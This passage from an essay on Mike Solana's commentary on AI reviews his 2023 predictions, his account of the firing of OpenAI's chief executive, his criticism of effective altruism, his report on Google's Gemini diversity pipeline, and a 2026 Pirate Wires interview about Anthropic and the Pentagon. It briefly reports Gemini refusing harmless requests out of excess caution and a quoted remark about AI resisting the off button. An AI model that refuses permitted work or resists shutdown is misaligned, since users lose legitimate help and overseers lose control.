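Solana no longer expected either Heaven or Hell. He thought current AI was impressive but "nowhere near advanced enough" to end the world by accident, and he noted with some amusement that even Yudkowsky did not consider ChatGPT an AGI. He joked that humanity had "at least five years or so", a period that ends in January 2028.

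In the meantime he expected disruption without a purpose. He complained of the techno-optimists' "abject failure to produce a compelling vision of the future", and said that most AI companies had not stated a goal. This was a little unfair to OpenAI, whose 2018 charter gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But the charter includes very little about what life would be like afterwards, which was what Solana was asking for. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published a much more detailed answer in October 2024, in an essay about curing most diseases and making a century's progress in biology in a decade.

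Solana also returned to science fiction. He had long preferred Spike Jonze's film *Her*, in which a friendly AI eventually leaves humanity in peace, to Alex Garland's *Ex Machina*, in which a robot kills her inventor. Now he faulted both films for dealing only with whether the machine will be nice or mean, and not with the consequences of the technology. The hero of *Her* still writes greeting cards for a living, in a world where software could write millions of them for almost nothing. This is a better criticism than the one he made in 2014, because it also applies to cheerful stories.

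The essay is mainly about power. The best language models were extremely expensive, and a few companies controlled them. If AI moderates social media, teaches children and decides court cases, someone has chosen what it learns from. Solana's example was a robot judge. An AI can only learn to interpret the law from earlier interpretations, and no training set can reconcile Antonin Scalia's originalism with Ketanji Brown Jackson's approach, so a human must pick. The public would believe the machine was impartial while living under "the rule of our programming kings". Solana concluded that, with annihilation some way off, the only alignment that mattered was between the people who control the robots and everyone else.

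That is a serious point, and he made it when most discussion of ChatGPT was about homework. But the word "only" is a mistake, because the owners of an AI system can't impose their values through it unless it does what they intend, and that is the technical problem he had set aside. A company with admirable values could still build a model that doesn't act on them. The two problems also make each other worse. The guest who described the coffee robot to Clearer Thinking added that a machine may never need to resist the off button, because companies whose share prices depend on AI won't press it.

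Between 2018 and 2023, Solana stopped treating fear of AI as a symptom and came to have fears of his own, though about office software owned by somebody rather than an all-powerful machine. He still turned questions about machines into questions about people. In "Rorschach" he asked what you would do with unlimited power, and in "Chaos" he asked the programmers much the same thing. One could apply his inkblot test to Solana himself. He had spent two years objecting that a handful of technology executives could throw a president off the internet, and when he looked at AI he saw a handful of technology executives quietly deciding what everyone may say. That his fear may reflect his earlier concerns doesn't make it wrong, and the same was true of Bostrom's.

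### How the 2023 predictions turned out

Solana saw "no reason" why AI could not replace nearly all legal work, and said a courtroom would soon test the idea. He had already interviewed Browder for Anatomy of Next about Browder's company, DoNotPay, and its "robotic lawyers", according to the Founders Fund listing. Browder planned for a defendant in traffic court to wear an earpiece and repeat whatever the AI told them to say. He also offered $1 million to any lawyer who would do the same before the Supreme Court. He dropped the traffic case later that month, before the hearing, after state bar officials threatened him with prosecution and possibly jail.

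In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, and the commission made the order final in early 2025. Lawyers took up AI quickly, sometimes with embarrassing results. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two of them and their firm $5,000 over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. The courtroom experiment never happened, so it provides no evidence of whether the software could have won. It does show an obstacle Solana hadn't mentioned: the law reserves most legal practice for licensed people, who have a strong incentive to keep it that way.

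Solana was much more accurate about code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Engineers still choose what to build and are responsible for the result, which fits Solana's prediction of "hybrid work".

AI began producing large amounts of writing before it could write well. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI was producing about half of new articles on the web, though it also found that few of the AI articles ranked well in Google searches. This resembles the flood of adequate material Solana feared in "Demonic". But his own clones did not take over Pirate Wires, where he hired people instead.

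The prediction about central control is the hardest to judge. Weeks after the essay appeared, Meta released a language model called LLaMA to researchers, and someone leaked it to the public. Companies in America, Europe and China have since published many models that anyone can download. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison was running one of them, the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop. A person with such a model can use it without permission, alter it, and keep it even if the maker withdraws it. Solana did not allow for any of this when he called AI "a centralizing technology".

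But very few organisations can afford to train a leading model, the strongest ones are still closed, and most people use AI through a company's app. A downloaded model also reflects its maker's choices. When the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, users soon found that its chatbot would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. That May, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. One person with the right access had altered the chatbot's answers for everyone, which is very close to what Solana had described.

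## His coverage of AI companies and the AI safety movement

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. Solana published his account, *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, in Pirate Wires that week. The essay is his fullest attack on effective altruism and the Rationalists, whom he blamed for nearly everything that had happened.

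### The OpenAI board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company to raise the money that large models require, but the non-profit's board kept control. The directors had a duty to the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, and no comparable duty to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote. The board chose its own new members, and after three of the nine directors left in 2023, the rest could not agree on replacements. That left six directors, any four of whom could dismiss the chief executive. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held two of the seats. The other four directors all voted to remove Altman: the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the Quora founder Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

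Solana called this structure "absolutely bananas", because even a greedy corporate board wants the company to succeed. He argued that directors who own no shares must want something else, and that in a small, closed group people want status. Because Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, he reasoned, they would seek status there, where few people had more of it than Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Solana's telling, members of "a kind of doomsday cult" took over a badly designed non-profit and tried to cripple the company to save the world from an evil AI god.

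Many of the connections he listed were real. Toner and McCauley both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and McCauley was on the British board of Effective Ventures, the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, which distributes the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had also invested in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Altman was angry about a paper she had published with two co-authors a month before the firing, which compared Anthropic's caution favourably with OpenAI's haste.

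Solana had no evidence that these ties decided the vote. Toner and McCauley were only two of the four who cast it. Solana called D'Angelo "arguably sane" and wondered whether the others had talked Sutskever into it. His evidence for Yudkowsky's influence was Yudkowsky's own posts. He took one about the firing as a sign that Yudkowsky believed he had influence over the board, and found it suspicious when Yudkowsky later denied having any. If a denial counts as evidence of influence, it is hard to see how Yudkowsky could have disproved the claim.

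Much of the rest is abuse. Solana calls Toner the "decel queen of darkness", suggests she might be a communist spy ("who knows!"), and describes McCauley as a film actor's wife.

Solana also quoted OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, to show that Altman had done nothing wrong, but the quotation weakens the essay's case. Lightcap told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". If Lightcap was right, the directors weren't acting on a fear about safety either. Emmett Shear, the board's new interim chief executive, whom Solana called a doomer, had also said publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

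### What came out afterwards

Later evidence mostly supports Lightcap and Shear. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the previous board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that Altman's conduct did not require the board to remove him.

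In a podcast interview that May, Toner said the board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after her paper came out, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She and McCauley wrote in The Economist the same month that senior leaders at OpenAI had complained to the board of "a toxic culture of lying". The directors' answer to the charge of fanaticism was that they could not supervise a man whose word they did not trust. The new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied by pointing to the WilmerHale findings.

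The strongest evidence against Solana's theory came from Sutskever, who testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Sutskever said he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of his material came from screenshots that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had given him. Solana's essay mentions Murati only as Altman's loyal friend, who tried to rehire him during her weekend as interim chief executive. So the case against Altman started with two of his senior executives, neither of whom was an effective altruist.

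Solana was right about some things. The board handled the firing terribly, and both WilmerHale and Sutskever described a rushed process. Toner did tell executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, though Solana turned this into a claim that destroying it would fulfil her mission as a director. His suspicion about Anthropic looks better founded now than it did then. Sutskever testified that the board discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, and that Toner seemed to him the most supportive. A director who cared only about Altman's honesty would not have needed a merger, but the board did need some plan, since it had just lost its chief executive and was about to lose its staff.

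He also applied his theory of incentives to only one side. If people without shares chase status, people with shares presumably chase money, and OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of theirs at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. About 700 of the 770 threatened to leave unless Altman returned. Many surely admired him, but they also stood to lose a lot of money if he didn't come back. The essay lists the directors' conflicts of interest but leaves out that Founders Fund had reportedly bought OpenAI shares that spring.

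### The doubt about Microsoft

For most of the essay Solana sided with the people who wanted Altman back, but near the end he questioned them. When it seemed that Altman and his staff would move to Microsoft, people who normally love start-ups cheered for one of the largest companies in the world. Solana asked what a powerful, centralising technology in Microsoft's hands would mean for censorship and competition, and why nobody seemed to care. "Our own cult, perhaps?" he suggested. He still thought the world would "probably" be better off with Microsoft in control than with the Rationalists.

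That answer is hard to reconcile with "Chaos", which argued ten months earlier that the only alignment that mattered was between the people who control AI and everyone else. OpenAI's non-profit board was an attempt, however clumsy, to give everyone else a say. It was one of the few bodies with the legal power to overrule the owner of a leading model and a duty to do so on the public's behalf. Solana treated the structure as a corporate blunder and didn't ask what should replace it. He could have argued instead that six self-appointed people were a poor choice for the job.

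Microsoft did not get control of OpenAI. It took a non-voting observer's seat on the board and gave it up in July 2024. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, while the non-profit kept the right to appoint the directors. Solana's forecast that Altman would never lose control again has held for three years. He also expected the "AI safety wheels" to come off if Altman was what he said he was. In May 2024, OpenAI broke up its team for controlling superhuman AI after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

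### Effective altruism as a cult

Solana's account of that weekend rests on a broader criticism of effective altruism. He described it as a movement that started with a sensible idea, funding important causes that other donors neglect. He was fairly kind about its early work, mocking only parts of it, such as a campaign to reduce the suffering of shrimp. In his view, the fear of human extinction then overtook the movement's other concerns and became a faith for atheists, with Yudkowsky as its pope.

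That history is wrong if measured in money. In 2023 the movement's donors were still giving more to global health, mostly for things like malaria nets and vitamin supplements, than to AI. The history is more accurate about where the movement's best-known thinkers and many of its ambitious young members had turned their attention. The nickname he gave Yudkowsky, "Bomb the Data Centers", also needs context. In Time that March, Yudkowsky had written that countries should sign a treaty to halt large training runs and be willing to enforce it with air strikes on a rogue data centre. The proposal was startling, but he meant it as a way for governments to enforce a law and wasn't inviting anyone else to use violence.

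The religious comparison is partly accurate. The Rationalists are a close community with founding texts, their own vocabulary and a belief about the end of the world, and members who know each other socially can persuade each other of things without good reason. But like "Rorschach", the comparison explains why people hold a belief without showing that it is false.

The belief also extends beyond the group. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Alexander, a prominent Rationalist himself, was answering people who think AI companies invented the danger to raise their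 share prices, which Solana had never claimed. But the survey also weakens the explanation that the fear comes from the habits of one small group, since few of the respondents can have been seeking Yudkowsky's approval. It doesn't show that the researchers are right, and they may have thought about the question for only a few minutes.

### Google and Gemini

In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot, Gemini, found that it drew black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms and often would not draw white people. Google stopped it from making pictures of people. About a week later, Solana published *Google's Culture of Fear*, which described how the system worked, based on interviews with Google employees.

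The most useful part of the article is his account of how Gemini handled image requests. When a user asked for a picture in the chat window, Gemini passed the request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite it for diversity. Engineers had trained this smaller model with LoRA, a method that takes little compute because it adds a small set of adjustable numbers to an existing model and trains only those. A third language model wrote the training examples, following several pages of Google's instructions on diversity. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become separate requests for an Asian mechanic laughing, a black woman with a wrench and a Native American in a hard hat. The image model then checked the rewritten requests against rules on subjects such as self-harm, children and real people. It drew the pictures, checked those too, and sent them back.

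If this is right, it explains how Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis without anyone at Google intending it. A system that adds diversity to every request will add it to a request for German soldiers in 1943, unless it is built to make exceptions for groups that were not diverse. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive then in charge of search, published a compatible explanation on 23 February. He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where a range was plainly wrong. He added that the model had become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, blamed a lack of thorough testing.

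Google had an ordinary reason to do some of this. Image models learn from pictures on the internet, and early ones tended to draw nearly every chief executive as a white man. OpenAI began adjusting its image generator, DALL-E 2, for the same reason in 2022. The scale of the effort seems peculiar to Google. A person close to the project told Solana that the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on diversity.

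That figure comes from one unnamed person. Unnamed employees also told Solana that Google had known about the problem before the launch, and that managers had passed over white men for promotion. He had documents for some smaller matters. Screenshots showed the company discouraging phrases such as "build ninja" and "sanity check", and an email announced that the Greyglers, a club for employees over 40, would change its name because not everyone over 40 has grey hair. The people who wrote to him were probably not typical. Employees who contact Pirate Wires about diversity policy are likely to dislike it already, and he acknowledged that most people at Google seemed happy there. Still, he spoke to people in many departments, and the details of the pipeline are too specific to be guesswork.

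Solana shared the anger of the many writers on the right who treated the Gemini story as one about left-wing politics, and he was as rude about the HR department, but he thought the politics were "only a symptom". He named two causes. One was the innovator's dilemma, in which a successful company holds back a new technology because it would damage its existing business. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on the advertisements beside search results. The other, which he thought more important, was that "nobody's in charge". The founders, the board and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had left employees unsure who made decisions. Teams rarely talked to each other, and HR, one of the few departments that reached the whole company, filled the gap.

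Solana thought politics was only part of Google's problem. Deleting the instructions would leave the company just as slow, so he thought it needed a "talented and ferocious manager". He guessed that Brin would soon step forward.

### Did Google lose AI?

Solana warned that if Google lost the AI race, and AI then replaced search, the company would shrink to a pile of cash, perhaps "a new kind of bank". The warning was conditional, but the article leaves little doubt that he thought Google was heading that way.

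Google did not lose. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first overall, when the model was open only to selected users. In November it ranked Gemini 4 Neon third, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Google's cloud business, which Solana wrote off as lost to Amazon and Microsoft, grew 82 percent to $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and had a $514 billion order backlog, according to *Aftermarket Harnesses*, a page on the investor Tomasz Tunguz's blog.

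Some of the pessimism was already exaggerated in 2024. Solana called Gemini "grossly inferior" to its largest competitors, but a month before the scandal a version of Google's chatbot had reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. He also wrote that Google had not won a new product category since Gmail, which dates from 2004, though Google released the Chrome browser and the Android phone system in 2008.

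The way Google recovered partly supports his diagnosis. In April 2024 Pichai moved the teams that build AI models into Google DeepMind, along with the Responsible AI team, which Solana had described as the main champion of the diversity system. That looks like an attempt to fix the isolation his sources complained about. Brin, who had come back to work on Gemini in 2023, stayed closely involved. But the reorganisation came from Pichai, whom one of Solana's engineers had compared to Steve Ballmer, the Microsoft chief executive often blamed for missing the smartphone. Google also had lasting advantages, including its own AI chips, an enormous income and the researchers at DeepMind. Solana mentioned the money and the researchers but gave them too little weight.

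### Since the Google article

Solana appears to have published little about AI under his own name since then, and no signed essay on Anthropic, AI regulation or job losses. The main exception is his October 2024 invitation to the second Hereticon. Its tone, at least, was different, as he invited people who feared AI, whom he had treated as members of a cult a year earlier.

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, alleged that effective altruists' money was manufacturing public distrust of AI. Solana's words support only part of this claim. In 2023 he had drawn attention to Moskovitz's fortune and his stake in Anthropic, but he presented them as a conflict of interest for two directors, not as an explanation of public opinion. He also suggested that the directors might be sincere: "they really do just think they're saving the world."

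Pirate Wires was still covering AI in the autumn of 2026, when it ran an explanation of new research into how AI models reason and a report on a data centre founder's tour of rural Colorado. It also ran an article about orgies among people in the Bay Area who expect AI to kill everyone, promising readers "an earnest philosophical inquiry" into what might explain the orgies.

In March 2026, just after talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon collapsed, Pirate Wires (2026) published a more substantial piece, an interview with Emil Michael, the official in charge of the Pentagon's AI work. Michael said he had inherited a contract with 25 pages of restrictions, including a ban on using Claude, Anthropic's model, to plan strikes. He wanted permission for any lawful use, but instead spent three months going through scenarios. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night, too fast for any human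 to respond. In another, a hypersonic missile leaves 90 seconds to act. He said Anthropic would grant an exception, then ask him to call whenever he needed another. Anthropic called this "patently false".

Michael said the worst moment came after the American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. An Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir, whose software used Claude, how the military had used Claude in the raid. Michael took this as a hint that Anthropic might switch off its model during an operation. Anthropic denied that too, and said it had only had routine technical discussions with its partners. Pirate Wires printed the denials and said at the start that this was Michael's account, but it gave him far more space than the company. It also asked him whether he found Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "just sort of annoying", and he said he did.

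A federal appeals court later shared Michael's worry about the off switch. In September 2026 it upheld, by two votes to one, the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a danger to security. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said.
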